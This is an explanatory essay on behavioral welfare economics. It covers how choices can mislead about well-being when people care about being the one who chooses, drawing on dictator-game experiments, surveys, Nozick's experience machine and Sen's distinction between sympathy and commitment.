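Economists have usually avoided the problem by assuming that people choose what is best for them and that an outcome is worth the same to a person whatever menu it comes from. Kőszegi and Rabin separate these two assumptions. If the second were true of Norma, having everything would be worth 2 to her whether she took it or received it, and anyone acting for her should split the money. Her choices don't support this assumption, which is the one that rules out the selfish Norma.

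Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem is more general than the example. It shows that for any pattern of choices and any situation the person might face, some account of her well-being fits all the choices and makes that situation the best one for her. If she always picks cake over a painful early death, her choices are still consistent with her being happiest when death is the only option. Nobody believes this, including Kőszegi and Rabin. But we reject it by relying on common sense about death, since she has never been able to choose her set of options without also being able to avoid dying.

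They also give a recipe for people like the selfish Norma. Such a person enjoys one thing but feels bad whenever she falls short of a rule about something else:

value = enjoyment − penalty × how far she falls short of the best she could have done by her rule

Norma enjoys each dollar she keeps, but her rule is to make the smaller share as large as she can. Suppose she loses 1.6 points for each dollar by which the smaller share falls short of the most she could have made it. If she keeps all $10 when she could have split it evenly, the smaller share is $0 instead of $5, so the outcome is worth 10 − 1.6 × 5 = 2 to her, while an even split is worth 5. If someone else gives her everything, she had no way to make the smaller share larger, so there is no penalty and the outcome is worth 10. Any penalty above one point per dollar makes her split the money. Her choices then follow the rule, but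 her well-being when others decide depends only on how much she gets. Kőszegi and Rabin can replace the enjoyment and the rule with almost anything, so what she chooses can differ in virtually any way from what is best for her when others decide.

### Letting people avoid the choice

An economist could respond by asking Norma whether she wants to be the one who divides the money. This is a meta-choice, a choice about which choices to face. In an example from Bernheim and colleagues, someone is indifferent between taking $2 and doing a decision task that would reliably earn her $3, so one might infer that making the decision costs her $1.

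In *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish*, Evren and Minardi (2011) explain why such choices look promising. Three people might give the same amount from the same menu for different reasons. Someone who enjoys giving of her own free will likes to have selfish options on the menu, even though she won't take them, because giving means more to her when she could have kept the money. Someone who cares only about where the money ends up doesn't mind what else was on the menu. Someone who gives out of an unpleasant sense of duty would like the generous options removed, so that she could keep her money with a clear conscience.

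These differences matter when a government wants to replace voluntary gifts with a tax, even one that leaves everyone with the same amount of money as before. Someone who enjoys giving would typically be worse off, someone who gives out of duty might be relieved, and someone who cares only about the final distribution would be unaffected.

Some people pay to avoid an opportunity to give. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, used the dictator game, in which one participant, the "dictator", divides money with an anonymous stranger who has to accept the split. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University each divided $10 in whole dollars with another student. They gave $2.40 on average, with about a third giving nothing and 30% giving half.

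Before carrying out these decisions, the researchers unexpectedly offered each dictator $9 to leave the game, in which case the other student would get nothing and never hear about it. Eleven of the 40 accepted. A dictator who wanted only money should have refused, because she could keep all $10 by staying, and so should one who cared about the other student, because she could keep $9 and give away $1. Leaving did not spare the dictators a hard decision, since they had already made it, or get them out of the experiment any sooner.

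Dana and colleagues suspected that the dictators wanted to avoid disappointing the recipient. In a second study they compared the ordinary game with a private version, in which the recipient got any gift as part of the payment for another task and did not know that anyone had made a decision. About a third of dictators across the two studies paid to leave the ordinary game, but only one left the private version. This is good evidence that many people give because the recipient knows they could, and it suggests that a friend would help them by keeping them out of such situations.

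Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, found that sharing fell significantly when people could avoid settings in which they could share. They concluded that some people share reluctantly and would prefer not to have the opportunity. When they paid people to enter the sharing setting, the total amount shared rose, but those who entered gave less on average because the payment attracted the people who shared least. In an earlier version, *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences* (2006), they also reported that when sharing was costly, fewer people entered, but those who did were generous. So a charity that looks only at the people who come to its dinner may learn little about how the rest of the town feels about giving.

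DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) used meta-choices to measure how much people dislike charity collectors calling at their homes. As Bernheim and colleagues describe the design, a person who is told of the visit in advance can decide whether to open the door, whereas without notice she learns who is there only after opening it. One might use her decision about the door to estimate what a ban on such visits would be worth to her, reasoning that if she would pay to avoid answering, a ban would benefit her by that amount.

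### When avoiding the choice is also a choice

Suppose someone offers to take over from Norma and promises to give her all $10. The selfish Norma wants this, but she turns it down because accepting would make her responsible for her friend getting nothing, and she would feel as guilty as if she had taken the money herself. Accepting is worth 2 to her and splitting the money is worth 5, so she splits it. An observer would conclude that she values her chance to share and would be worse off without it. In fact, if someone had taken over and given her the $10 without asking, that would have been worth 10 to her.

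More than a quarter of Dana and colleagues' dictators took the quiet exit because the other student would not find out. That helps someone who worries about what the recipient will think, but not Norma, who minds being responsible whether or not anyone knows. Eighteen of the 40 dictators gave something and turned down the $9. Some of them were presumably glad to give, and others may have been like Norma. The experiment cannot distinguish between them, so it may undercount the people who would be happier if someone else had kept the money for them.

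Even when someone leaves, the price she pays need not equal the benefit of never having had the choice, because she may feel bad about leaving. Bernheim and colleagues tested this with a survey about a collector for a children's hospital, in which 496 respondents passed the checks on their answers. In one scenario they knew who was at the door and could leave it shut, and in another they were out and saw the visit later on a doorbell camera. The hospital gets nothing either way, yet respondents inclined to be generous expected to feel much guiltier if they had left the door shut themselves, by more than 30% of the scale's length. A ban would spare them this guilt as well as the conversation on the doorstep. They were only imagining these visits, so the exact figure may not mean much, but it is easy to believe that leaving the door shut feels worse than being out.

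One could go further and let people choose between sets of menus. When someone picks a dish, she has often already picked a restaurant, and before that a type of cuisine. Bernheim and colleagues ask what an economist could learn if he saw her choices at every level up to some highest one. They assume that the value of what she ends up with is

value = value if someone else assigns it + feelings about choosing at each level

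and that she has no such feelings at a level where she has only one option. Their Proposition 1 is that the first part remains completely open. Whatever values the economist cares to give to the assigned outcomes, he can find feelings to go with them that predict all the same choices at every level he has observed.

The selfish Norma values having everything at 10, but guilt subtracts 8 if she brings it about, whether she keeps the money herself or accepts an offer from someone who will give it to her. The generous Norma values having everything at only 1, but having had a say in the matter adds 1. Both women therefore value it at 2 by either route, and both decline the offer and split the money. The proof extends this example to any number of levels. The economist subtracts an amount from the value of an assigned outcome, adds the same amount to her feelings about choosing, and passes any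 leftover difference up to the next level. At the top, the difference becomes a number attached to the highest menu. Like W, this number affects none of her choices, because she did not choose that menu.

He can escape this result by assuming that the choice at the highest level carries no feeling. Norma's refusal of the offer would then show that she likes an even split better than having everything, which is true only of the generous Norma. He cannot test the assumption with the choices he has. If he offers her a choice between highest-level menus, he creates a new highest level that requires the same assumption. Bernheim and colleagues also prove that he cannot test it at a lower level and work upwards.

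He might still argue that the assumption is reasonable, since guilt may fade as a decision gets further from its consequences. Bernheim and colleagues accept that this could happen, and that meta-choices might then work, but they see little psychological reason to expect it in general, because choosing a restaurant can stir up feelings just as choosing a dish can. The reason the feelings fade also matters. If Norma accepts the offer only because it is so convoluted that she doesn't realise her friend will get nothing, her acceptance doesn't show what she wants.

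Kőszegi and Rabin describe a similar problem with self-control. A man may be happier with no sweets in the house but never throw them out, because doing so would make him feel weak. People may also welcome a restriction only if they choose it themselves. In another of Bernheim and colleagues' surveys, 44% of respondents said that a higher penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early would make them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19% said so if the government imposed it. A government that looked only at who signed up for the penalty would overestimate how many people wanted it imposed. Choosing something cannot show how a person would feel about having no say in it, because the choice gives her a say.

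### What can settle the matter

Norma's behaviour is still good evidence that, if she has to decide, splitting the money is better for her than keeping it, because W cancels out whenever two options are on the same menu. But someone who proposes to decide for her needs to know more than her behaviour shows.

Often he can safely assume what her choices don't show. If she always picks oranges over apples, he can buy her oranges without worrying about guilt or pride. Kőszegi and Rabin think that economists' assumptions are usually reasonable enough, and that choices should remain a primary source of evidence about well-being. They want economists to admit to making these assumptions, and to look for other evidence where there is a particular reason to doubt them.

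Sharing money is one such case, and Rabin questions a conclusion from his earlier work on it. Charness and Rabin had found that most people would choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each, which seems to show that they don't much mind coming out behind. But when Loewenstein and colleagues asked people how they would feel about various settlements of a dispute, they were less satisfied when the other side got more, even if their own share stayed the same. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that the choices are no reason to dismiss these answers, because people may dislike coming out behind but dislike hurting a stranger even more.

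Researchers can also compare people who face different menus, without asking them to choose between the menus. Kőszegi and Rabin cite work by Gruber and Mullainathan, who found that people likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. If the researchers accounted for other differences between those places, and if the reports of happiness are reliable, this is evidence that the taxes leave such people better off. It doesn't show whether smoking is a mistake or whether they dislike being tempted, but a government setting the tax may not need to know. In a sharing experiment, Bernheim and colleagues combine people's choices with their reports of feelings such as guilt and pride.

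Someone who knows Norma may have simpler evidence. If he asked her what to do with the money, she would be the one choosing again. But perhaps an aunt once left everything to Norma and nothing to her friend, without consulting either of them. He could ask Norma how she felt about that, and her answer would not change who got what.

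## Estimating preferences from choices and reported feelings

Norma might say that she enjoyed her aunt's money but felt a little guilty about her friend. Her answer doesn't show how much guilt it would take to offset the pleasure of a given amount of money, which someone acting for her needs to know. Bernheim and colleagues propose to learn this from her choices, which show how she trades one feeling against another. Choices show this only when she is the one choosing, so the method also uses her reported feelings, which can cover what other people do to her.

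### Adding up hunger and fatigue

Bernheim and colleagues object to the simpler approach of asking Norma how happy she is overall and letting her do the weighing, because her answer would depend on how she understood the question. Suppose a man rates his hunger at 3 and his fatigue at 6, where higher numbers mean that he feels better, and nothing else affects how he is doing. When a researcher asks how happy he is overall, he says 4. He must have given hunger twice the weight of fatigue, because (2 × 3 + 6) ÷ 3 = 4. When the researcher then asks how satisfied he is, he says 5. This time he has given fatigue twice the weight of hunger, because (3 + 2 × 6) ÷ 3 = 5.

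The man feels the same both times, but "happy" makes him think more about his stomach and "satisfied" more about his energy. We can't tell from either word which weights are right. Bernheim and colleagues call this the Aggregation Problem.

Even if the man rates his happiness by reading an inner gauge, the rating puts all the weight on one sensation, and we would need a reason to think that this sensation captures everything he cares about. Ratings are still useful when his hunger and fatigue both improve, because he is then better off whatever the weights are. The weights matter when one feeling improves and another gets worse, as can happen when Norma gets money at her friend's expense.

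### Working out what each feeling is worth

To estimate Norma's preferences, an economist first asks her how each option in a set of decisions would make her feel. He then works out how much weight each feeling must have to explain her choices. Finally, he asks how she feels about outcomes that someone else has assigned to her, and applies the same weights to those feelings.

Suppose that only pleasure and guilt matter to her, and that a point of pleasure counts for 1. Keeping the whole $10 would bring her 5 more points of pleasure than splitting it, but also 4 more points of guilt. She splits it, so a point of guilt must count for more than 1.25. Another day she finds a banknote in the street and keeps it, which brings her 5 points of pleasure and 2 of guilt, so a point of guilt must count for less than 2.5. More decisions would narrow the range, and we'll assume the value is 2.

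| What happens | Pleasure | Guilt | Value (pleasure − 2 × guilt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She splits the money | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| She keeps everything | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Someone else splits it | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Someone else gives her everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |

These are the values of the selfish Norma. The economist could not distinguish her from the generous Norma by her choices alone, but can do so by asking how she would feel about being handed everything, because the generous Norma would feel bad.

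Norma chooses according to the guilt she expects to feel, so the economist should use her expectations to estimate the weights, even if they are wrong. When he evaluates what someone else has assigned to her, he should use the feelings she actually has.

### The sharing experiment

Bernheim and colleagues tried the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2021. Their main results come from 2,365 participants, who each played seven dictator games with a partner. Every game offered a more equal and a less equal division. In the first, the participant could take $2 and give the partner $0.50, or take $4 and give the partner nothing. Over the next three games, the partner's payment in the more equal option rose to $2. Over the last three, the participant's payment in the less equal option fell from $4 to $2.50. The proportion who chose the more equal option rose from 32% in the first game to 83% in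 the last.

The participants also saw a computer assign the same divisions, one at a time. If one of these counted for payment, the partner learned that the participant was not responsible for it. About half the participants also played opt-out games, in which they could take a payment and leave without the partner hearing about the game. The researchers paid out one randomly selected outcome, so any decision could affect what people were paid.

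For each outcome, participants rated seven feelings from 1 to 5. Two were broad, happiness and overall satisfaction. The other five were guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, and how fair and how unfair the outcome felt, which they rated separately. In the games where they chose, they rated the options they had turned down as well. The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted the choices in the dictator games. In their model, an option's value is the weighted sum of its ratings, and

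probability of choosing the more equal option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*D*))

where *D* is the value of the more equal option minus the value of the less equal one. If the two are worth the same, *D* is zero and the probability is one half.

Overall satisfaction and happiness had the most influence on choices. Raising overall satisfaction from the bottom of its scale to the top, with the other ratings unchanged, made a participant 39 percentage points more likely to choose an option. The increase was 31 points for happiness and 28 for financial satisfaction. Guilt lowered the likelihood by 13 points and unfairness by 10. Pride and fairness had almost no separate influence.

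Guilt improved the prediction of people's choices beyond what happiness or satisfaction could predict, so neither measure captured everything that people wanted. Guilt also had more weight in choices than in the overall ratings. It had 29% as much weight as financial satisfaction when people chose, but only 18% as much when they rated their happiness. For pride, the figures were 15% in choices and 32% in happiness ratings. A planner who maximised reported happiness would therefore give pride more weight, and guilt less, than people do when they choose.

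This counts against happiness ratings only if choices are the right standard. A hedonist could answer that people let guilt influence their decisions too much and that the happiness ratings are closer to the truth. Bernheim and colleagues use choices as the standard because they want to measure what people desire. They also keep happiness and satisfaction among the seven ratings, and their estimates depend heavily on these two, so in practice the method corrects happiness ratings more than it replaces them.

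The dollar values come from comparing outcomes with cases in which the computer gave the participant some money and her partner nothing, without mentioning an alternative. An outcome is worth $3 if it is as good for her as being assigned $3 in this way. By this measure, one more step on the five-point guilt scale lowers an outcome's value to a participant by about 46 cents if her other ratings stay the same.

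### When the computer decides

In the game that offered either $2 each or $4 for the participant and nothing for the partner, taking the $4 was worth only $2.31 to the average participant. It would have been worth the full $4 if the computer had assigned it. Choosing the even split was worth $4.34, more than the $4 the two partners received in total.

Across the seven games, a less equal division was worth $1.03 more on average to participants when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves (95% confidence interval $0.88 to $1.19). A more equal division was worth $0.37 more ($0.24 to $0.50). Each average covers only the participants who had picked that option. For all participants and both options, the advantage of the more equal division was $0.80 larger when people chose for themselves than when the computer chose for them. A planner who copied their choices would therefore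 overestimate how much they gain when he imposes the more equal division.

The planner would still often impose the right division. The average participant valued choosing the even split at $4.34, and being assigned it was generally better still, so it was better for her than being assigned all $4. The selfish Norma, by contrast, would have wanted the $4. The planner is wrong about people who only narrowly favor the more equal option when they choose for themselves. Bernheim and colleagues estimate that he would overstate the share of people who are better off with the more equal division by between 7% and a little over 15%, depending on the game. If the true share were half, he would put it between about 54% and 58%.

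People also gained when the computer chose the more equal division, which is surprising because they reported much more pride when they chose it themselves. One reason they gained is that the computer usually didn't show them the alternative. A participant who picks $2 each knows that she has given up $4, but one who is assigned $2 each may never think of it. The researchers told a quarter of the participants in the main part of the experiment which division the computer had rejected. This reduced the value of the more equal divisions by $0.38 ($0.07 to $0.72) but had no clear effect on the less equal ones.

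| | Gain when the computer chooses a less equal division | Gain when it chooses a more equal division |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected division not mentioned | $1.03 ($0.88 to $1.19) | $0.37 ($0.24 to $0.50) |
| Rejected division shown | $0.76 ($0.51 to $1.03) | $0.17 (−$0.06 to $0.42) |

For the more equal divisions, much of the gain seems to come from the participant not knowing about the larger payment. For the less equal divisions, most of the gain remains even when she knows exactly what her partner missed, which suggests that she minds being responsible. Someone acting for her therefore also has to consider whether she will find out what else he could have done.

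### The price of opting out

In the opt-out games, participants could leave for $5, $4, $3.50 or $3. Well over half left when the payment was at least as much as they could get by staying, and many left even when it was less.

These decisions do not show what the game was worth to people, because leaving with $4 did not feel the same as being assigned $4. Participants who left valued the money less than if the computer had given it to them. They still preferred leaving to staying and openly taking the same amount, by $1.15 ($0.97 to $1.34). The option to leave also made the more equal division worth $0.42 less ($0.21 to $0.62) to those who stayed and chose it.

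Guilt about leaving makes people reluctant to go, so a price based on their decisions will be too high. The temptation of the exit makes staying less attractive, so the price will be too low. The two errors could cancel out, but in two of the three games that the researchers tested they did not:

| Game | Value implied by decisions to leave | Value from reported feelings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
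| $2 and $1.50, or $4 and nothing | $3.82 | $3.88 | −$0.06 (−$0.26 to $0.14) |
| $2 each, or $4 and nothing | $4.11 | $5.01 | −$0.91 (−$1.21 to −$0.63) |
| $2 each, or $3.50 and nothing | $3.87 | $4.77 | −$0.90 (−$1.24 to −$0.60) |

The selfish Norma's refusal to leave would wrongly suggest to an observer that she valued the chance to share. Here, people's decisions to leave caused the opposite error, making the chance to share look less valuable than it was. Having the option to leave seems to have caused this. When Bernheim and colleagues recalculated the last two values from the feelings people reported when they could leave, they got $4.25 and $3.76, much closer to what the decisions implied.

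### Money, health and careers

People's choices about a few dollars between strangers may be a poor guide to decisions that worry them deeply. In March 2025, Bernheim and colleagues ran three online surveys about larger matters, including the ones about savings penalties and charity collectors. In one, they asked people which important decisions they avoided thinking about because of the feelings involved. Respondents named 3.4 on average, and 58% mentioned financial decisions, 38% health and 33% careers.

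In another survey, about 80% of respondents said they would do better financially if they spent more time on such decisions. 84% said the same about their health, and 71% about their careers. When the researchers asked these people why they didn't spend the time, between 45% and 49% gave at least one reason to do with the experience of deciding, such as stress, feeling overwhelmed or a dislike of complexity. Between 28% and 39% said they lacked time. People who dislike complexity may just dislike effort, but someone acting on their behalf can spare them that too.

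Suppose a woman values a simple pension plan at 6 points and a better one at 9, but working out the details would cause her worry that takes away 2 points for the simple plan and 7 for the better one. She picks the simple plan because it leaves her with 4 points rather than 2. An adviser who works out the details for her should choose the better plan rather than copy her choice, because she picked the simple plan only to avoid the extra worry.

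But she may not want him to interfere. The same survey asked people to imagine regular reminders to plan their finances, health or careers. In one version they signed up for the reminders, and in the other the government made everyone take part. They expected to feel worse if the government imposed the reminders, and the largest difference was in anger. The answers about savings penalties followed the same pattern. If resenting the adviser's interference makes the woman with the pension feel more than 5 points worse, she would have been better off choosing the simple plan herself.

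In the sharing games people were better off when someone else decided, but in these surveys they expected to be worse off. One possible explanation is that a computer dividing a few dollars doesn't tell anyone how to live, while a government that sends health reminders implies that people can't look after themselves. If so, the gains from the computer's choices may not carry over to decisions by an employer or a ministry, even when the money is the same. The surveys don't show how large the losses would be, because the researchers asked how people felt about imaginary policies but did not estimate weights for those feelings.

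### How far to trust the estimates

The National Bureau of Economic Research published the study as a working paper in 2024, with a revision in 2025. Its working papers are not peer-reviewed, according to the cover. The largest payment in the games was $5. The researchers also estimated one set of weights for everybody, which suits a planner acting for many people. But a friend acting for Norma needs to know how much guilt matters to her, which may differ from the estimate for everybody.

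The method also relies on people's reports of their feelings, which don't have to be accurate as long as they are consistent. If everyone reported half the guilt they felt, the estimated weight on guilt would double and the values would not change. It would be a problem if people were franker about guilt when the computer had made the decision, because the same rating would then represent different amounts of guilt.

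Participants might also have adjusted their ratings to justify what they had just chosen. The researchers therefore had 187 other people rate their feelings before choosing, and found no meaningful difference in the ratings or the weights. Another 188 people rated their present and future feelings separately, in case a single answer mixed the two arbitrarily. The two sets of ratings were very similar.

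Some evidence suggests that the seven ratings leave something out. If they covered everything relevant, participants would choose each division half the time whenever the weighted ratings were equal. When the researchers allowed for a leaning one way or the other, they estimated that people would pick the more equal division only about 43% of the time. Bernheim and colleagues regard this leaning as small, and allowing for it changed the weights on the main feelings little. At their exchange rate, though, it is worth about $0.60, not much less than the $0.80 by which choices overstated the advantage of equality. The missing influence could distort the comparison if it comes from the act of choosing, but it does little harm if it is equally strong when the computer decides.

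The researchers also checked whether the weights stay the same from one setting to another. Weights estimated from the opt-out games predicted choices in the dictator games very well, although financial satisfaction seemed to matter more when people could leave. This is encouraging, but people were choosing in both settings. The method's main claim is about outcomes that the computer assigned, so there were no choices for the weights to predict. The method therefore still needs an untested assumption, that a given amount of guilt is equally bad for a person whether or not she chose the outcome. Bernheim and colleagues had shown that methods using choices alone need an untested assumption too. This one is easier to believe than the assumption that guilt disappears when a decision has enough stages.

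The method also assumes that people ultimately want only certain states of mind, a view called mental statism. People can still be generous on this view, because another person's good fortune can make them happy. Suppose, though, that a woman shares because she wants her partner to have the $2, and would also feel guilty if she kept everything. The method can explain her choice only by her feelings, so it may attribute the choice to guilt. When the computer gives her the whole $4, she feels less guilty, so the method estimates that her partner's loss matters less to her. But she may want him to have the money just as much as before, and only feel less to blame. To the extent that participants were like her, the $0.80 is too high.

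Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, show why this assumption matters with the case of a man whose taxes the government raises by $100 to help families who have lost their homes in a flood. He would gladly have paid for this, but he never hears about the flood and assumes that the government has wasted his money. The tax makes him worse off if only his states of mind count, but better off if it matters whether the world is as he wants it to be. Bernheim and Taubinsky find neither answer entirely satisfactory, and suggest using his own preferences to determine how much his feelings count against the facts. They admit that those preferences are hard to learn, because anyone who asks him about his false belief has to tell him that it is false.

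## Caring about more than one will experience

The taxpayer who never hears about the flood still wants its victims to get his money, although whether they get it makes no difference to how he feels. People often make choices with aims like this. A woman sends money to a hospital in a country she will never visit. A man who promised his dying father never to sell a wood still turns builders away years later. Another woman asks a friend for an honest opinion of her singing, though she suspects she would be happier without it.

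All three may well feel satisfied at having done the right thing, but this doesn't show that they were after the feeling. The donor is pleased because she thinks her money helped somebody, and that would hardly please her if she didn't care whether the patients recovered. Suppose she could choose between a gift that reaches the hospital but that she then forgets, and a gift that a thief intercepts while she receives a forged letter of thanks. If she cared only about the feeling, she would choose the letter. Her accountant could easily forge one, but few donors would want him to.

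### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the general case in 1974 by imagining a machine that would give a person a completely happy life without her ever realising it wasn't real. He argued that if she would refuse to plug in, she must care about something besides her own experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* identifies the argument's target as mental statism, which Bernheim and colleagues assume when they value outcomes by people's feelings.

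Critics reply that people may refuse for other reasons, such as preferring the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) presses this objection by reversing the story so that people learn their lives so far have been simulated and can choose to unplug. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should now be eager to unplug. De Brigard had put such a choice to 72 American undergraduates in an earlier experiment, and concluded from their answers that people may be reluctant to abandon the life they know, whether real or simulated.

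However, someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she has ever known, while in Nozick's story it is unclear whether someone who joins it could keep her relationships. A woman who stays for the sake of her husband and children isn't just biased towards the familiar. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, accepts that Nozick's story produces biased answers but finds that the alternatives do too, and ran several experiments to develop a less biased one.

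The objection is also weaker against a claim about what people want than against a claim about what is good for them. If someone stays in the machine although her life would be more pleasant outside, then unless she is only dreading the upheaval, she wants to continue a particular life and not just to have pleasant experiences. Her choice then counts against mental statism as much as a refusal to plug in does.

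Similarly, some people refuse the machine because others depend on them. A philosopher asking whether reality is good for a person has to set such refusals aside, because they may reflect duty rather than her own good, but someone acting on her behalf should take them into account. If a mother won't plug in because her children need her, her refusal shows that she wants more than pleasant experiences, whatever we conclude about her well-being.

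### Decision utility and experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the value that a person's choices place on an outcome, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain that the outcome brings her. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) explains that Kahneman proposed judging public policy by experienced utility because choices can't show whether people choose well. An economist who assumes that whatever people choose is best for them can't discover when they have made a mistake.

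Loewenstein and Ubel share this worry but doubt that experience alone is a better standard. People with paraplegia or kidney failure often report moods close to those of healthy people. A government that counted only moods might therefore spend little on preventing either condition, though patients say they would make great sacrifices to recover. Loewenstein and Ubel asked patients with a colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties into a bag, to imagine they had ten years to live. The median patient would have given up 18 months of that time to have normal bowel function again.

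Loewenstein and Ubel argue that people value things such as meaning and the ability to do things, even when these have little effect on how happy they feel. But the patients may instead have been seeking happiness and overestimated how much happier they would be without the colostomy. To tell these explanations apart, we need to compare people's choices with both the happiness they expect and the happiness they get.

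### When people choose the less happy option

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) made this comparison by surveying 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and 633 students at Cornell University. Respondents read about imaginary decisions between two options, such as a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied, though some answered only one of these questions.

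The two answers agreed 83% of the time. Their disagreements were usually in a consistent direction, as these results from the Cornell students show. The percentages exclude students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First option, or second option | Chose the first, but expected to be happier with the second | Chose the second, but expected to be happier with the first |
|---|---|---|
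| More pay, or more sleep | 23% | 1% |
| A boring internship that helps their career, or an interesting one that doesn't | 35% | 3% |
| A highly selective college, or a more sociable one | 22% | 3% |
| A friend's birthday dinner they had promised to attend, or a concert | 15% | 7% |
| Fame as a painter after death, or a higher income now | 8% | 17% |
| An apple, or an orange | 2% | 3% |

The painter's decision comes closest to a pure test of caring about what one will never experience. Benjamin and colleagues asked students to imagine a painter who enjoys two styles equally. One style earns $40,000 a year and will be important after the painter's death, while the other earns $60,000 and will have no lasting importance. Only 8% chose the fame while expecting the money to make them happier, and about twice as many chose the money while expecting the fame to make them happier. In a Denver version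 of the scenario, the figures were 2% and 14%. These surveys give little sign that many people would sacrifice happiness for posthumous fame.

They don't show that the other students who chose fame were pursuing happiness, though. Most of them expected to be happier with it, perhaps because they would enjoy thinking about their future admirers. A painter can want her work to last and be happy because she expects it to. The overall 83% agreement between choices and expected happiness doesn't show that people are pursuing happiness either. People are usually pleased to get what they want, so their choices will often match their expected happiness even if they are pursuing something else.

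To find out what else mattered, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options in eleven other respects, such as health, social life and sense of purpose. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices within each scenario, the eleven other considerations alone for 21%, and all twelve together for 41%. After happiness, the most influential considerations were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status, but even a sense of purpose had only about a quarter as much weight as happiness. The other considerations mattered more in some of the important decisions. For the internships, adding them to expected happiness raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 37%.

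Choices and expected happiness disagreed 22% of the time, whether students were asked about happiness in life as a whole or in the few minutes after choosing. This suggests that the disagreement wasn't just a matter of giving up happiness now for more of it later, though some students who took the boring internship did mention long-term career success. Only 7% of students said that any such disagreement in their answers was a mistake.

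Respondents might also have chosen what they thought they ought to choose. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) admit in *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, an earlier version of the study, that people under social or moral pressure may not reveal what they really prefer. But they point out that respondents tended to favour money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness, and pressure would probably make them favour it less. This is a fair answer for the jobs but not for the birthday dinner. Some of the 15% who would miss the concert may care about the friend's evening, and others may only dread being the person who broke a promise.

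These decisions were all imaginary, but Benjamin and the same three co-authors studied a real one in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). Graduating medical students in the United States rank the hospital programmes where they would like to spend their three to seven years of residency, and a central system matches them to programmes. The system gives students almost no reason to misreport their preferences. The researchers surveyed 561 students who had submitted their rankings but did not yet know the results. The students rated each of their top four programmes from 1 to 100 for how happy and how satisfied with life they expected to be there, and for nine features such as prestige.

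Suppose that two programmes differ by 20 points on one feature and are equal on the others. The study's estimates imply these chances that a student puts the better one first:

| Feature on which one programme is better | When choosing | When predicting happiness | When predicting satisfaction with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% | 53% |
| Desirability for her partner | 63% | 52% | 53% |
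| Career prospects | 65% | 54% | 59% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% | 63% |

Prestige therefore affected students' choices but not how happy they expected to be as residents. A student might have expected prestigious training to make her happier later, so the researchers also asked about the first ten years of her career, the rest of it, and retirement. They combined these predictions with the one for the residency, weighted to best match the students' choices. Even then, a 20-point advantage in prestige raised the chance that a residency would rank higher in predicted happiness to only about 51%.

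About 18% of the invited students completed the survey, so the exact figures may not hold for all medical students. But the study makes it hard to attribute the gap to carelessness or to the choices being hypothetical. It leaves open why a student gives so much weight to her partner's wishes. She may want him to live somewhere he likes, or she may not want to be the one who made him move. If hospitals assigned residents without asking them, only the first motive would give her a reason to hope for his favourite city.

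### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. A person feels sympathy when someone else's troubles make her worse off. She acts from commitment when she does what she thinks is right even though she expects another option to leave her better off. In Sen's example, a person who feels sick on learning that others are being tortured has sympathy. If the knowledge doesn't make her feel worse, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she has a commitment.

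Keeping the news from the sympathetic person would spare her distress, but that doesn't mean she wants it kept from her. She may be distressed because she wants the torture to stop. So an agent can't conclude from her distress that she cares only about her own feelings.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who acts from commitment goes against her own preferences. On Hausman's account she doesn't, because he treats preferences as total rankings that include moral commitments. She gives up some of her own good but still does what she most prefers. But such a ranking mixes two kinds of reason. A student who keeps her promise to attend the dinner ranks going above not going, whether she cares about her friend's evening or about being true to her word.

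Philip Pettit separates two things Sen might mean by commitment. A commitment could change a person's goals, for example by making her care about her neighbour's success, and Pettit finds nothing puzzling in that. Or it could lead her to set her own goals aside and act on her neighbour's. Pettit finds this much harder to accept, because once she has decided to help her neighbour, helping him seems to be one of her goals. Sen defended the second possibility with the example of an airline passenger who is enjoying the sun at his window. The man in the next seat can't see his computer game in the sunlight and asks him to pull down the blind. The passenger thinks the game is a waste of time, but he lowers the blind because he doesn't think he should impose his own goals on other people.

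Pettit and Sen disagree about how to describe the passenger, and the answer matters to a flight attendant who has to decide for him whether to lower the blind. If he has come to want his neighbour to enjoy the game, she should lower the blind. If he was only refusing to put his own wishes first, he may be delighted when she announces that all blinds must stay up.

### Two questions for an agent

An agent therefore needs to know whether a person's reason for her choice concerns her own part in it or the outcome. A concern about being the one who chooses may no longer apply when somebody else chooses, but a concern about the outcome still does, because the hospital's patients are just as ill whoever failed to send the money.

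To separate these concerns, it helps to ask whether she would still want this if someone else brought it about, and whether she would still want it if she never learned of it. The agent usually has to answer from what he knows of her, because asking her about a pending decision gives her a say in it and tells her what the second question supposes she never learns.

When the guest chooses her own fruit and leaves the last mango, she doesn't want to be the one who eats it. When a friend hands out the fruit, that wish no longer applies if she just dislikes reaching for the mango, but it still applies if she is leaving it for a child. In that case, the second question is whether she would want the child to have it even if she had gone home and would never hear what happened. If so, her friend should save it for the child after she leaves. If not, perhaps she only wanted to avoid seeing a disappointed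 child.

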